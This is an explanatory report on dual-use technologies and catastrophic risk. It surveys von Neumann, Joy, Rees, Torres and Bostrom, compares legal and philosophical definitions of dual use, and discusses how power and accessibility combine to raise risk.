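# Dual-use technologies and catastrophic risk

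## What is the claim, and where does it come from?

A dual-use technology is a technology, material or body of knowledge that people can use both for good and to cause serious harm. Uranium enrichment is the textbook case, because the same centrifuges can make fuel for a power station or material for a bomb, depending on what the operator wants. Many writers on existential risk (roughly, the risk that humanity ends or never recovers from a catastrophe) hold that the gravest dangers today come from technologies that are both dual-use and extremely powerful, and that the danger grows as these technologies become more powerful and available to more people.

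Export officials often use "dual-use" more narrowly, for goods with both a civilian and a military use, but the claim depends on the wider sense. Two other terms are central to it. The *power* of a technology is the size of the effects, good or bad, that one use of it can produce. Its *accessibility* is how little money, skill, material and organisation a user needs. A kitchen knife is dual-use and very accessible, but it has too little power to destroy a city. An enrichment plant can help to destroy a city, but few organisations other than states could build and run one. These writers worry about a technology as powerful as the plant, with accessibility closer to the knife's.

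A *catastrophic risk* is the risk of an event that kills a large share of humanity or wrecks civilisation for years. An *existential risk* is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's potential. A plague that killed a third of humanity would be catastrophic, but not existential if the survivors rebuilt. Torres (2016), in *Agential Risks*, words the definition of existential risk differently, following the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2002 version, which requires total annihilation or a permanent and severe drop in the quality of human life. Torres calls the risk of such a drop a "stagnation risk" and illustrates it with the prospects of present-day North Koreans or Palaeolithic people.

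*Misuse* is deliberate harmful use. An *accident* is harm that the user did not intend, such as the escape of a germ from a laboratory. Torres calls these terror and error. The dual-use argument covers both, which is easy to miss because so much of the writing is about terrorists. A side effect is different from both. For example, a coal-fired power station warms the climate even when it works exactly as its owners intended.

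### Von Neumann's diagnosis

*Can We Survive Technology?*, an essay by the mathematician John von Neumann published in *Fortune* in June 1955, already contains much of the modern claim. Von Neumann wrote as an insider, since one of his computers had played a key part in building the hydrogen bomb and he sat on the US Atomic Energy Commission.

Von Neumann's argument starts with the industrial revolution, which brought cheaper energy, easier control and faster communication. He thought people had mostly used the extra speed to do bigger things in the same time, rather than the same things in less time, because human reaction times and habits fix the pace of most activities. Economies, armies and states therefore came to operate over ever larger areas. From the middle of the eighteenth century to the early twentieth there was always more territory to expand into, and this expansion relieved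 the tensions that new technology created. Von Neumann called this room to expand a safety factor. He argued that it was running out, because the earth has a fixed size and the reach of technology was already nearly global.

His evidence was military. He wrote that by 1940 even the larger countries of continental Western Europe were too small to stand as military units, and only Russia could take a major defeat without collapsing. Since 1945, he added, better aircraft and communications might have made Russia too small as well, even without nuclear weapons. He expected that existing nations would soon be as unstable in war as a country the size of Manhattan would have been against the weapons of 1900.

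Von Neumann concluded that nuclear energy, automation, communications and climate control were all useful but could also be used for destruction. On this view, nuclear weapons are an extreme case within a family of techniques that includes power generation. Climate control is a clearer example. He thought people would learn to alter rainfall, weaken hurricanes and warm or cool whole regions, and that some of this would cost about as much as building a railway system. Anyone who knew enough to do this for good would also know enough to wage climatic warfare. The effects would cross borders, since action in the Arctic might determine the weather in temperate countries.

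From there von Neumann concluded that the more useful such techniques could be, the more they can destabilise. This is the conclusion that matters most for the later argument. Both effects grow with the scale on which a technique works. A method that could end droughts across a continent would be far more useful than one that waters a field, and it would also do far more harm if used against an enemy. The claim isn't true of all technologies, and von Neumann, who wrote "could" and "can", didn't say it was. Sewers and spectacles have done enormous good without giving anybody the means to threaten a neighbour. But the claim is hard to fault when applied to techniques that control large amounts of energy or large parts of nature.

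The forecasts that accompanied von Neumann's diagnosis have a mixed record. Energy did not become free within a few decades, and nobody deliberately controls the climate. But in 1955 he also noted that carbon dioxide from coal and oil might already have warmed the world by about one degree Fahrenheit. He told his readers that most first guesses about how technology changes society turn out wrong. Given what came later, the bigger limit is that he treated states as the dangerous actors. He expected more nations to acquire destructive capabilities and doubted that bans on particular technologies would hold, but he did not worry about individuals or small groups.

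### From states to individuals

Scientists began to worry seriously about the end of humanity because of nuclear weapons. They later worried about environmental breakdown, and then about what Beard and Bronson (2023), in *A Brief History of Existential Risk*, call disruptive technologies, such as AI and biotechnology. These technologies meant that a new kind of actor could cause a catastrophe.

Bill Joy, then chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, made the case in his 2000 *Wired* essay "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us". Dario Amodei quotes its central passage in *The Adolescence of Technology*. Joy wrote that nuclear weapons had, at least for a time, required rare raw materials and protected information, and that biological and chemical weapons programmes had tended to require large-scale activity. He argued that genetics, nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of molecules)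 and robotics would require neither large facilities nor rare materials, so they would put whole new classes of accidents and abuses within reach of small groups. He foresaw "a surprising and terrible empowerment of extreme individuals".

A news report in The Register (2000) identified destructive self-replication as Joy's main concern. Self-replication is important to the argument because a germ or tiny machine that copies itself can start as a small quantity in a small room and still spread across the world, so the size of the effect no longer depends on the size of the effort. Power and accessibility then rise together. In 2000 such machines were still speculative, but the germs already existed.

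Three years later the British cosmologist Martin Rees made a similar case in a book published as *Our Final Century* in Britain and *Our Final Hour* in America. Rees recalled in the New Statesman (2014) that he had put a question mark after the British title and his publisher removed it. The prologue, which the bookseller eCampus reproduces, imagines that millions of people could each set off a doomsday machine, so that one irrational act or one mistake would be enough. Rees immediately doubts that the world could ever reach this state, which he compares to a house of cards too tall to build. He makes a more modest forecast for the near term, that perhaps within a decade some individuals would be able to cause harm on the scale of the worst terrorist attacks of the day. In an article for *Times Higher Education* shortly before the book came out, Rees wrote of millions of individuals rather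 than "some", with no further argument for the larger number. The difference is important because the worry depends so heavily on how many people have the means.

The book's best-remembered line gives present civilisation no better than a fifty-fifty chance of surviving the century. Rees presents this in the prologue as his opinion, without a calculation. In *Our Fragile Future*, an interview with Vision, he explained that by not surviving he meant a setback as bad as a catastrophic nuclear war, and that he thought it unlikely that everyone would die. The estimate covers all causes together, including nuclear war and environmental damage, so it doesn't show how much of the danger Rees attributes to new technology.

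### Torres's three kinds of risk

Torres's 2016 paper sorts existential risks into three kinds by their source. The first is natural risks, such as supervolcanoes, asteroid impacts, gamma-ray bursts and pandemics that arise without human help. Technology might prevent some of these; a spacecraft could deflect an asteroid, for example. The second is by-products of industrial civilisation, mainly climate change and the loss of species, which build up without anyone intending them. The third is the misuse of advanced dual-use technologies, such as centrifuges and gene-editing tools. Gene editing might help scientists to cure diseases or help terrorists to make a pathogen. In Undark's *On Humanity’s Tenuous Future*, Rees made nearly the same distinction between the stress that a growing population puts on ecosystems and the misuse of new technologies "by error or by design".

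Unlike other kinds of catastrophic risk, the dual-use kind requires a user. Torres illustrates this with two imaginary worlds. One has many technologies capable of wiping out a species, but its population is peaceful and compassionate. The other has only one such technology, but its population loves war. Torres thinks the second world is more dangerous, although counting only the technologies would suggest the opposite.

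Torres then explains why the dual-use kind is growing. Many of the technologies are becoming exponentially more powerful, and some are also becoming more accessible to groups and individuals, so more people are able to harm society. But harming society is much easier than ending humanity, so a rise in the number of people who can do the first does not by itself show a rise in the number who can do the second. Torres also grants that few people would want to cause extinction, since they would have to accept their own death and desire everyone else's. The argument does not depend only on motive, though, because Torres thinks far more people might cause a disaster by mistake than on purpose. If millions of hobbyists handled dangerous microbes with almost no oversight, their good intentions would not prevent spills.

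Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, restated the argument in January 2026 in terms of motive and ability. He argues that large-scale destruction requires both, and that few people have both, since somebody with the training to release a plague usually has a promising career and a lot to lose. He fears that AI could give the ability to people who have the motive. His version depends almost entirely on who can use a technology, whereas von Neumann's depended on how far its effects reach.

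### Three separate claims

Writers often conflate three claims that need different evidence. The *possibility claim* is that dual-use technologies can cause a catastrophe. The *ranking claim* is that they are the largest source of catastrophic or existential risk. The *trend claim* is that the risk from them is rising.

The possibility claim is the easiest to accept. Beard and Bronson recount that nuclear arsenals were capable of destroying civilisation within a few years of Hiroshima. Those arsenals rest on the same physics as nuclear power. This is enough to establish the claim for states, but it is still a forecast for small groups.

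The ranking claim needs much more support, because it is a comparison and so requires some estimate of the other kinds of risk too. Torres asserts it at the start of the paper and later attributes it to "many existential riskologists". The case looks good against natural hazards, since supereruptions and major asteroid impacts are so infrequent, as Rees points out in the prologue, that people now alive will probably never see one. The comparison with climate change is harder. The answer also depends partly on what counts as misuse of a dual-use technology. The ranking claim starts out strong if nuclear war between states counts, but it is a bold prediction if the category covers only what individuals and small groups might do with new biology or software.

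The trend claim can be true even if the ranking claim is false, since a risk can double every decade from a tiny base and stay small for a long time. A large risk can also shrink. Beard and Bronson follow the Doomsday Clock, on which the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* shows how close to disaster it judges the world to be. The *Bulletin* set the Clock at three minutes to midnight in 1984 and at seventeen minutes in 1991, after the superpowers had signed arms treaties and the Cold War had ended. The Clock reflects judgement rather than measurement, but the direction of the change seems right. People still knew how to build a bomb in 1991, so politics can lower the risk from a technology without reducing its power. More power and wider access raise the risk if nothing else changes, but other things often do change.

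Rees and the cognitive scientist Steven Pinker both accept the possibility claim but disagree about the odds, and they made a bet on it. Rees wagered that "bioterror or bioerror" would cause a million casualties in a single event beginning no later than the end of 2020. Pinker took the other side in 2017, with a $400 stake and the winnings to go to charity. The terms excluded natural pandemics, so when the bet fell due in January 2021, the result depended on the origin of Covid-19. *Martin Rees and Steven Pinker* (2021), which the two wrote together, reports that neither man would rule out a laboratory leak, so they put off settling. The bet was still open in June. Either result would have done little to change the ranking and trend claims, because a million casualties is roughly one person in eight thousand, far from a large share of humanity, and one event, or none, is weak evidence about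 a trend.

Pinker argued that few people want senseless destruction, and that only a fraction of them have the knowledge, skill and discipline to engineer a pathogen. Rees answered that even one success is too many if the damage spreads around the world. Both points can be true. The number of people who are both willing and able is small partly because the skill is rare, and Joy and Amodei's version of the trend claim is that the skill will become more common.

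## What makes a technology dual-use?

The claim that dual-use technologies are the largest source of catastrophic risk depends on what counts as dual-use. The claim is almost trivial if nearly everything qualifies, but if the term covers only goods that armies want, it leaves out much of the biology and software that worried Joy and Rees. Lawyers, ethicists and arms-control researchers define the term differently, mostly because they use it for different purposes.

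Dual-use technology is much older than the term. In 1909 the German chemist Fritz Haber showed how to make ammonia from hydrogen and the nitrogen in the air, and by 1913 Carl Bosch of the chemical company BASF had a factory making it this way. Ammonia is the raw material for most nitrogen fertiliser and for the nitric acid used to make explosives. Germany had been importing most of its nitrates from Chile. When the British blockade cut off those imports in the First World War, synthetic ammonia helped keep German munitions factories going. A large share of humanity now eats food grown with fertiliser made by the same process.

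Concern about dual use became prominent with nuclear energy in the 1950s and spread to biology in the 1970s, according to Riebe, Schmid and Reuter in *Creative Uses of IT*. Nuclear specialists worried mostly about hostile states, while people in the life sciences worried more about terrorists, which helps explain why the term now has a military meaning and a broader one. Its exact origin is unclear. Righetti and Boulanin (2026), in *Is open robotics innovation a threat to international peace and security?*, credit the US Office of Technology Assessment with coining it in the 1990s. The philosopher John Forge (2009), in *A Note on the Definition of "Dual Use"*, says only that it was in use by 1993, when it appeared at the start of one of that office's reports. That report probably didn't introduce the term, because the philosopher Martin Hähnel (2024), in *Conceptualizing dual use*, traces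 it to export control and cites a 1992 book for the civilian-and-military meaning. By the end of 1994 the EU had a regulation on "dual-use goods", as the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium (2021) records.

### Civilian and military use

The European Union's current law on dual-use exports, *Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2021), defines dual-use items as items, "including software and technology, which can be used for both civil and military purposes". The definition also covers anything that could help someone develop, make or use nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, or the means of delivering them. The US Export Administration Regulations have a similar definition, in *"Dual use" and other types of items subject to the EAR*, that also mentions terrorism.

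The EU defines dual-use items as those with both civilian and military uses, which, read literally, would include lorries, radios and boots. It therefore requires an export licence only for items on a control list, plus some unlisted items that raise suspicion. For example, an exporter needs a licence for an unlisted pump if the authorities have warned that the buyer may want it for a chemical weapons programme. The EU applies the same approach to surveillance tools that a government might use for internal repression. Police spying on dissidents is not a military use, so the legislators had already found the distinction between civilian and military uses too narrow.

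The EU's dual-use control list has ten categories, from nuclear materials to aerospace, and covers a lot of ordinary trade. Member states authorised €77.6 billion of dual-use exports in 2024, about 3% of all goods exported from the EU, according to the European Commission's *Report highlights EU's continued efforts to improve effective control of exports* (2026).

Items also move on and off the list. The National Law Review's *EU export control list update* (2026) describes the changes that took effect on 20 November 2026. Rechargeable battery cells used to need a licence if they stored more than 350 watt-hours per kilogram, and now need one only above 500. A cell that stores 400 watt-hours per kilogram therefore came off the list that day, although the cell itself hadn't changed. The threshold for machines that build DNA fell from chains of more than 1,500 bases (the letters of the genetic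 code) to chains of more than 500, so the list now includes machines that make shorter chains. The list records what governments have agreed to license and doesn't explain what dual-use items have in common.

A more basic problem is that "military" doesn't mean "harmful". Righetti and Boulanin give the example of Betaflight, an open-source program for flying small drones, which Ukrainian manufacturers now use in attack drones. Many people would call that legitimate self-defence. Conversely, someone who released a dangerous virus for private reasons would do terrible harm without any military purpose.

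### Benefit and harm

In *Concept of Dual Use* (2018), the philosopher Seumas Miller sets out three definitions. One is the civilian-and-military definition. Another counts research or technology as dual-use if people can use it both for good and, through weapons of mass destruction, for harm. This definition doesn't mention armies and still covers the gas centrifuge, but it depends heavily on what counts as a weapon of mass destruction. Riebe and colleagues point out that a definition in US law covers toxic chemicals, disease organisms and radiation. It doesn't cover cyber weapons, even though sabotage of critical infrastructure could kill many people.

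Miller prefers a wider definition, in which the harmful use must either involve weapons, usually weapons of mass destruction, or aim at large-scale harm, with or without a weapon. He wants to cover gain-of-function research, meaning experiments that give an organism new or stronger properties, because it can be dangerous even when nobody has a military purpose or turns the organism into a weapon. He also distinguishes a brick, which becomes a weapon when someone hits another person with it, from a germ, which needs processing before it can serve as one. He assumes that the benefits are large in scale too, so a kitchen knife probably doesn't qualify.

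This seems to be the best of the three definitions, but all three concern harmful purposes, so they leave out accidents, such as a laboratory worker unintentionally letting a virus escape. Torres thought that such errors might be a bigger danger than terrorism. A definition used to think about catastrophe has to include them.

### Risk, threat and Forge's definition

Forge was answering a challenge from the ethicist David Resnik, who had asked for a definition wide enough to include everything of real concern and narrow enough to keep control manageable. A definition that covers anything people can use for good or harm is too broad to manage, because scissors can stab people, and nails, timers and mobile phones can all go into improvised bombs. But a definition that covers only goods with a military use leaves out the virus experiment.

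He solves this by asking who might do harm at a particular time and place. He speaks of *risk* when there is some likelihood that people will use an item to design or produce a purpose-built weapon, and of *threat* when a group actually intends a bad use. An item counts as dual-use if that risk is high enough, or if there is a serious enough threat that it will go into an improvised weapon, provided that weapons development is not its intended or main purpose. The item can be research, a physical object or a technology, by which he means the plans and know-how for making something.

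The same object can be dual-use in one country and not in another. Bombers have used ammonium nitrate, a common fertiliser, so Australia and Saudi Arabia regulate its supply. Forge thought the threat of car bombs had fallen in Northern Ireland over the previous ten years and assumed there was none in Iceland. He even suggested that scissors are dual-use between airport security and the exit from baggage claim.

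The definition also depends on values. Forge counts all weapons innovation as bad, including work that friendly states do in the name of defence, and admits he does not argue for this. Someone who thinks a deterrent keeps the peace would classify some of this research differently.

Riebe and colleagues object that the definition leaves out technologies that could cause harm without being part of any weapon, which is the accident problem again. Forge thinks it pointless to classify objects as dual-use when they are so widely available that nobody could control them. That makes sense for a regulator, who would be wasting effort. But a dangerous item could then drop out of the category just as it became easiest to get, which is the situation Joy and Amodei fear.

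### Dual use as a relation

The example of the airport scissors suggests that whether an item is dual-use depends partly on who might use it and in what setting. Hähnel develops this idea by comparing three views. *Determinists* treat dual use as a built-in property of certain items, which leads naturally to control lists. *Intentionalists* hold that almost anything can become harmful if its user wants it to. *Social contextualists* look at how the people who make, exchange and use an item deal with one another.

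He favours the contextualist view but keeps parts of the other two. He holds that a dual-use problem requires an item already suited to both good and bad uses, and someone for whom it was not meant who intends to misuse it. Suppose a company sells a precision valve to an apparent fertiliser firm that is really a front for a weapons programme. The sale is part of a dual-use problem, but an inspector could not discover this by examining the valve.

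Hähnel then proposes classifying cases by whether the risk is direct or indirect, who would misuse the item, and who would suffer. A centrifuge poses a direct risk because its operator can use it to make bomb material. A large language model, an AI system trained on vast amounts of text to produce text, also poses an indirect risk because it can help people learn about dangerous technologies or create new ones, and nobody knows in advance which technologies those will be. He calls this a higher-order risk and thinks it is much harder to assess.

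These questions help in judging a particular sale or research project, but requiring that somebody actually intends misuse makes the definition too strict, especially for knowledge. Well-meaning researchers can still have a laboratory accident, and a finding that interests no terrorist this year might interest one in twenty years, when nobody can withdraw it. Dual use is better understood as a relation between an item and its *possible* users, with the number and intentions of the actual users treated as evidence of how large the risk is.

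### Materials, equipment, techniques and knowledge

How easily an item can be controlled also depends on whether it is a material, a piece of equipment, a technique or knowledge. Ammonium nitrate is a material, so a bomber needs a fresh supply for each bomb, and a shop can refuse to sell it. A centrifuge is a piece of equipment, which inspectors can find and count. Any number of factories can adopt a technique, such as ammonia synthesis. Knowledge, such as a finding about how a virus spreads, costs almost nothing to copy.

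A material can be dual-use even if the knowledge behind it isn't worth restricting. Forge notes that the chemistry of ammonium nitrate is first-year university material and that details of the industrial process are widely available. He also observes that a single failure to control the supply of an object isn't permanent, whereas knowledge of how to make a weapon stays known.

Somewhat confusingly, export law uses the word "technology" for information about how to develop, produce or use goods. The EU rules cover such information even when someone describes it over the telephone. However, the 2025 version of the EU control list, in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2003* (2025), exempted information in the public domain and "basic scientific research", meaning work done mainly to learn about fundamental principles, without a specific practical aim. The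 legal status of a virus experiment could therefore depend on whether its aim was to understand transmission or to design a vaccine, even though the results might be equally useful to an attacker.

A *general-purpose technology*, such as electricity or computing, is one that people use for a great many tasks across the economy. It can also be dual-use, because "dual-use" describes whether some of a technology's uses do serious harm, not how many uses it has. Riebe and colleagues report a contrary argument by Lin that information technology is general-purpose and should not count as dual-use in the way that physics, biology and chemistry do, because handling information isn't directly harmful.

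Lin is right that calling a general-purpose technology dual-use is not very informative. Electricity, for example, powers both bomb factories and bakeries. It is more useful to know the technology's *uplift*, or how much it improves a person's ability to complete a harmful task compared with working without it. Centrifuges give a nuclear bomb programme a great deal of uplift. Researchers have to measure how much uplift a language model gives a would-be poisoner.

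### Five cases

The table applies each definition to five examples. The last row uses the broad sense, in which any serious harm is enough.

| Definition | Kitchen knife | Ammonia synthesis | Gas centrifuge | Experiment on how a virus spreads | Large language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civilian and military use | Yes, if read literally, but not on the EU list | Yes, through explosives | Yes, and on the EU list | Yes, if it could help a weapons programme; basic research may be exempt | Yes |
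| Benefit, and harm through weapons of mass destruction | No | Doubtful, because ordinary explosives don't normally count | Yes | Only if the results could help someone to make a biological weapon | Only if it helps people to make such weapons |
| Benefit, and harm by weapons or on a large scale | Probably not | Yes | Yes | Yes, if someone could use the results to cause a large outbreak | Yes, if it helps with either sort of harm |
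| High enough risk or threat of use in weapons | Only where an attack is a real threat | Yes in 1914; less clear now that the process is so widely known | Yes, if its main purpose is fuel | Yes, if a weapon is likely enough to follow | Yes, on the same condition |
| Item, users and setting together | Only with a hostile user | Depends on who runs the plant and who buys the product | Depends on the operator; direct risk | Depends on who obtains the results | Depends on the user; direct and indirect risks |
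| Any benefit and any serious harm | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The gas centrifuge is the easiest to classify. It is a physical machine with a few well-understood uses, the kind of item that export controls handle most naturally. The virus experiment and the language model get a conditional answer in most rows. Both have clear civilian value, and Righetti and Boulanin note that the US and Chinese armed forces reportedly use Meta's Llama models. But it is uncertain how much either would help someone cause mass harm, and no definition can settle that.

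### Is technology morally neutral?

The claim that guns don't kill people is a version of the view that technology is morally neutral and only its users do right or wrong. This view is partly correct. Hähnel, citing the philosopher Joseph Pitt, accepts that technologies cannot themselves perpetrate misuse. Torres's two imaginary worlds also support the view up to a point, since the peaceful population was safer despite having many more deadly technologies.

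The usual view is that a technology's design makes some uses easier than others. Designers call the actions that an object visibly makes possible its *affordances*. In *Differential Technology Development*, Sandberg applies the idea to aircraft, whose invention made bombing an evident possibility. His other example is nuclear explosives. Engineers could in principle use them for enormous excavations, as the American Project Plowshare proposed, but their use as weapons is far more obvious. The coffee machine, an example that Hähnel takes from the philosopher Luciano Floridi, is at the other extreme. People could misuse one in many ways, but they normally just make coffee with it.

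Two plainly useful technologies can also differ in this way. Righetti and Boulanin compare an open-source surgical robot with flight software for drones. They judge the drone software riskier, though someone could hurt people with either, because it is easier to misuse directly and a drone can travel and so do harm on a larger scale.

The neutrality thesis is right that a technology can be blameless, but wrong that technology makes no difference to how much harm people do. If somebody replaced all the kitchen knives in a town with hand grenades, the town would become more dangerous even if everyone's character and intentions stayed exactly the same, because some quarrels and many mistakes would kill several people at once. A technology can therefore make harm more likely or more severe, and anyone estimating catastrophic risk needs to know about both effects, whether or not the technology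 is to blame.

Design can limit the misuse of devices more easily than the misuse of knowledge. A drone maker can program its aircraft to stay out of certain areas. But a discovery about what makes a virus spread more easily may help both a vaccine developer and an attacker, and there may be no way to redesign it so that it helps only one of them.

### A working definition

Resnik's dilemma is mainly a problem for regulators, who have to decide which items need a licence or a review. They can't require either for everything that might hurt someone, so governments have written narrower official terms for particular fields, including risky biology research and powerful AI models. But an analysis of catastrophic risk can use a broad definition, as long as it then sorts technologies by their power and accessibility.

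This report uses *dual-use technology* in the broad sense of anything that people can use for good but that can also cause serious harm. The harm need not involve a weapon or an army, and either the good use or the bad one may come first. Accidents count too, so a technology can be dual-use even if no one is planning to misuse it.

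## Why are power and dual usability more dangerous together?

*Dual usability* here means how readily people can use the same capability for harm as well as good. Matches and uranium enrichment are both dual-use under the broad definition, but matches are not considered a catastrophic risk. Enrichment is more worrying because it is also powerful. Neither power nor dual usability is enough to cause alarm on its own.

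Power and dual usability are more dangerous together because power increases the harm a technology can do, dual usability makes misuse more likely, and the two effects multiply. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper on what very fast technological progress might bring, new technology can raise the risk of a global catastrophe either by increasing humanity's destructive power or by making people more likely to use it. Nuclear weapons increased the destructive power of the world's explosives about ten-thousandfold between 1925 and the 1980s. Dual usability gives people an innocent reason to acquire a technology and makes bad users hard to tell from good ones. If one technology can do ten times as much harm as another, and people are ten times as likely to misuse it, its expected harm is a hundred times as great.

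| | Hard to turn to harm | Easy to turn to harm |
|---|---|---|
| **One use has large effects** | Disease-outbreak monitoring: one early warning could stop a pandemic | Nuclear fission: one power station can supply a city and one bomb can destroy it |
| **One use has small effects** | Measles vaccine: one dose protects one person | Matches: one match can light a stove or burn down a house |

In *Which Future?* (2026), the physicist Michael Nielsen observes that societies live with matches by making the surroundings safer, with better materials, alarms and fire codes, rather than by putting guardrails on the match itself. The United States spent more than $300 billion on fire safety in 2014.

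A technology's place in the table also depends on the world around it. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023), Nielsen imagines a planet covered in magnesium dust, where fire is unknown until somebody learns enough chemistry to start one. The first fire then consumes everything in its path, so a match would belong in the top row on that planet. Similarly, whether a germ can cause a pandemic depends partly on how well people's immune systems already cope with it.

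### The argument, premise by premise

Joy, Rees and Torres each rely on something like this argument:

1. One use of the technology can do enormous harm.
2. The technology has benefits, so people build it and spread it.
3. The people who get it differ in their motives and in how careful they are.
4. Nobody can reliably block the harmful uses while allowing the good ones.
5. Defences do not automatically cancel the harm.

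Therefore, unless something changes, somebody is likely to do enormous harm with it sooner or later, through malice or by mistake.

Each premise is a matter of degree, and dropping one while keeping the other four is the easiest way to see what it contributes.

If no single use of a dual-use technology could do much harm, people would still misuse it all the time, as they do matches and knives, but society would survive and could learn from its mistakes. In *ASI existential risk* (2025), Nielsen describes this as humanity's usual strategy of allowing innovation, then responding to problems as they arise. He thinks that for every failure like asbestos or leaded petrol, there are thousands of innovations whose early problems existing institutions largely overcame. But the strategy only works if the early problems are small enough to survive, and a first mistake that killed a billion people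 would leave little room for a second attempt.

Few people have a reason to build a destructive technology that has no good use. In 1950 the physicist Leo Szilard proposed a type of hydrogen bomb that would spread so much radioactivity that, he projected, a small number could make the whole world uninhabitable. As far as Nielsen knows, nobody has ever built one. However, military benefits can also give people a reason to build a technology. The United States and the Soviet Union built tens of thousands of ordinary nuclear warheads to deter each other. Removing a technology's civilian benefits would therefore mainly remove companies, hospitals and hobbyists as users, while armies would remain.

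If everybody were kind and careful, as in Torres's peaceful world, most of the danger would also disappear. Some would remain, because careful people can only guard against dangers they have thought of. The designers of Castle Bravo, an American hydrogen bomb test in 1954, were some of the best physicists in the world and had every reason to calculate the size of the explosion correctly. They expected 6 megatons and got 15, because an ingredient they had assumed was inert reacted. The fallout killed people and exposed more than a thousand to serious radiation.

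If a perfect filter let anyone use a technology for good and nobody use it for harm, wide access would be safe however powerful the technology was. Nuclear energy has an imperfect filter, because a bomb needs fissile material (the uranium or plutonium that sustains the explosion), which is hard to make and which governments guard. Knowledge is much harder to filter. Gene therapists, for example, want viruses that can infect human cells without the immune system stopping them, and the same properties would make a harmful virus more dangerous. Nielsen concludes that any sufficiently deep understanding of nature is dual-use, because people who can control a system well enough to improve it can very often use the same control to make things worse.

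The last premise is that new threats will not automatically come with cheap, universal protection. If they did, attackers and careless users could do little damage. Nielsen doubts that they will, because a discovery can come quickly, while defending against it often requires a whole society to coordinate through slow institutions. This is only a tendency, and defenders do sometimes have the advantage, but the argument holds if defence fails even once against a powerful enough threat.

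The argument is therefore fairly strong but not conclusive. "Sooner or later" could mean ten years or ten thousand. The argument also assumes its premises are independent, when they sometimes work against each other. The more harm a technology can obviously do, the harder governments will try to restrict it, and so the fewer people will have it. This has happened with fissile material, but it is less likely when nobody recognises the danger until the technology is widespread.

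### Bostrom's urn and the "easy nukes"

Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the best-known version of the argument, is about that last possibility. Bostrom compares invention to pulling balls out of a giant urn. White balls are beneficial inventions, and grey ones are mixed blessings or moderately harmful. A black ball is a technology that, by default, destroys the civilisation that invents it. People can't put balls back, because they can't un-invent things. Humanity hasn't drawn a black ball yet, and Bostrom thinks this is due to luck rather than wise policy.

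Bostrom's main example is an alternative history of the atomic bomb. Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in September 1933. A bomb turned out to require several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both very difficult to produce. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a piece of glass, some metal and a battery had been enough.

Szilard would first have tried secrecy. But to persuade other physicists to stop publishing, he would have had to tell them why, which would spread the secret. If he didn't tell them, they would probably carry on. If he convinced the US government to ban nuclear physics, the physicists who lost their jobs would wonder why, and some would work it out. Scientists in other countries would make the discovery anyway. The government could then try to confiscate the ingredients, but no modern society can do without metal, and glass is everywhere.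 Punishment would not deter people who were willing to die. In Bostrom's *optimistic* version, many cities are destroyed, people live without glass or electricity, and the authorities watch everyone and execute people for owning the wrong materials.

The dual-use items in this story are the glass, metal, battery and physics used to make the bomb, which itself has no civilian purpose. They are impossible to control because they are so useful that everybody already has them. A danger can therefore spread because its ingredients are useful, even when the finished product has no civilian use, and a regulator who looked only at finished products would miss this.

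Nielsen argues that the story bears on the real world even though physics doesn't work that way. A kilotonne of explosive energy is a little over 4 trillion joules, and that much electricity would cost roughly $50,000 at about 5 cents per kilowatt-hour. Nuclear weapons are expensive because of which materials work and how hard those are to make, not because of the energy required. Nobody knew these facts before doing the research.

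Another reply is that if there were an easy way to cause mass destruction, it would already have occurred by chance in nature and humans would not exist. Nielsen thinks this is partly reasonable. But even over billions of years, natural processes have produced only a tiny fraction of the possible arrangements of matter, while people who understand what they are doing can make the dangerous ones directly.

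Neither answer shows that the urn contains a black ball. Bostrom says this is an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that there isn't one. The opposite view, which Nielsen calls the Friendly World Hypothesis, is that humanity is extremely unlikely ever to find capabilities that make its own destruction nearly inevitable. He regards the two hypotheses as the ends of a scale.

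### When does a technology count as a black ball?

Bostrom's hypothesis has a condition attached. If technological development continues, he proposes, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, *unless* the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". This is his name for how the world is currently run, and it has three features:

- States have limited ability to police individuals. They can't make it virtually impossible for a person or small group to do something illegal, even something that more than 99% of people strongly oppose.
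- The world has limited ability to govern itself. It has no reliable way to solve global problems that require cooperation, especially when countries think their vital security interests are at stake.
- People and states have a wide range of motives. Many act largely out of self-interest, and a few would destroy civilisation even at a high cost to themselves. Bostrom calls these few the "apocalyptic residual".

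"Devastation" means any event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than 50% in world GDP that lasts for over a decade. Today, 15% of the population is about 1.2 billion people, a share more than twice the combined toll of both world wars and the 1918 influenza pandemic. World GDP fell by an estimated 15% or less in the Great Depression and mostly recovered within a few years. Bostrom deliberately set the threshold below extinction, so his hypothesis covers catastrophic risk in general, not only existential risk.

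The "easy nukes" are what Bostrom calls a *Type-1 vulnerability*, a technology so destructive and so easy to use that, under the default condition, the apocalyptic residual makes devastation extremely likely. The more destructive the technology is, the less easy it has to be to count. Bostrom imagines a team of five semi-skilled people working for a year. A technology that let them make one bulky bomb of a few kilotons might not count, because the great majority of cities would probably survive. It would count if they could instead make a germ that can kill billions after a single release, because only one such team in the world would have to succeed.

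At the other extreme, each attack can be much smaller if almost anybody can carry one out. It would take 1,200 attacks that each killed a million people to reach the 15% threshold. Terrorists acting independently could together carry out that many, even though no single terrorist could. The first premise in the list above is therefore a little stronger than it needs to be, because moderate harm from each attack is enough if there are enough attacks.

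Bostrom also guesses that halving the number of people with apocalyptic motives would cut the risk from Type-1 vulnerabilities by only 5% or 10%, because nobody knows how destructive the technology would be. It might let one person kill a million people or everyone alive, a range of almost four orders of magnitude. Halving the number of attackers is a change of only 0.3 orders of magnitude, so it would make the difference between survival and devastation in only a small share of the possible cases.

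The weakest part of this reasoning is the estimate of the residual's size. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to it, which would be over 8,000 people today. His main reason is that human character is so diverse that some small fraction of people would choose any given action, however terrible. He mentions Al-Qaeda and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, both of which sought nuclear and biological weapons, but two organisations are weak evidence for the number of individuals. If the true figure were one in a billion, the world could probably survive the "easy nukes", though perhaps not the germ.

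### The asteroid-deflection dilemma

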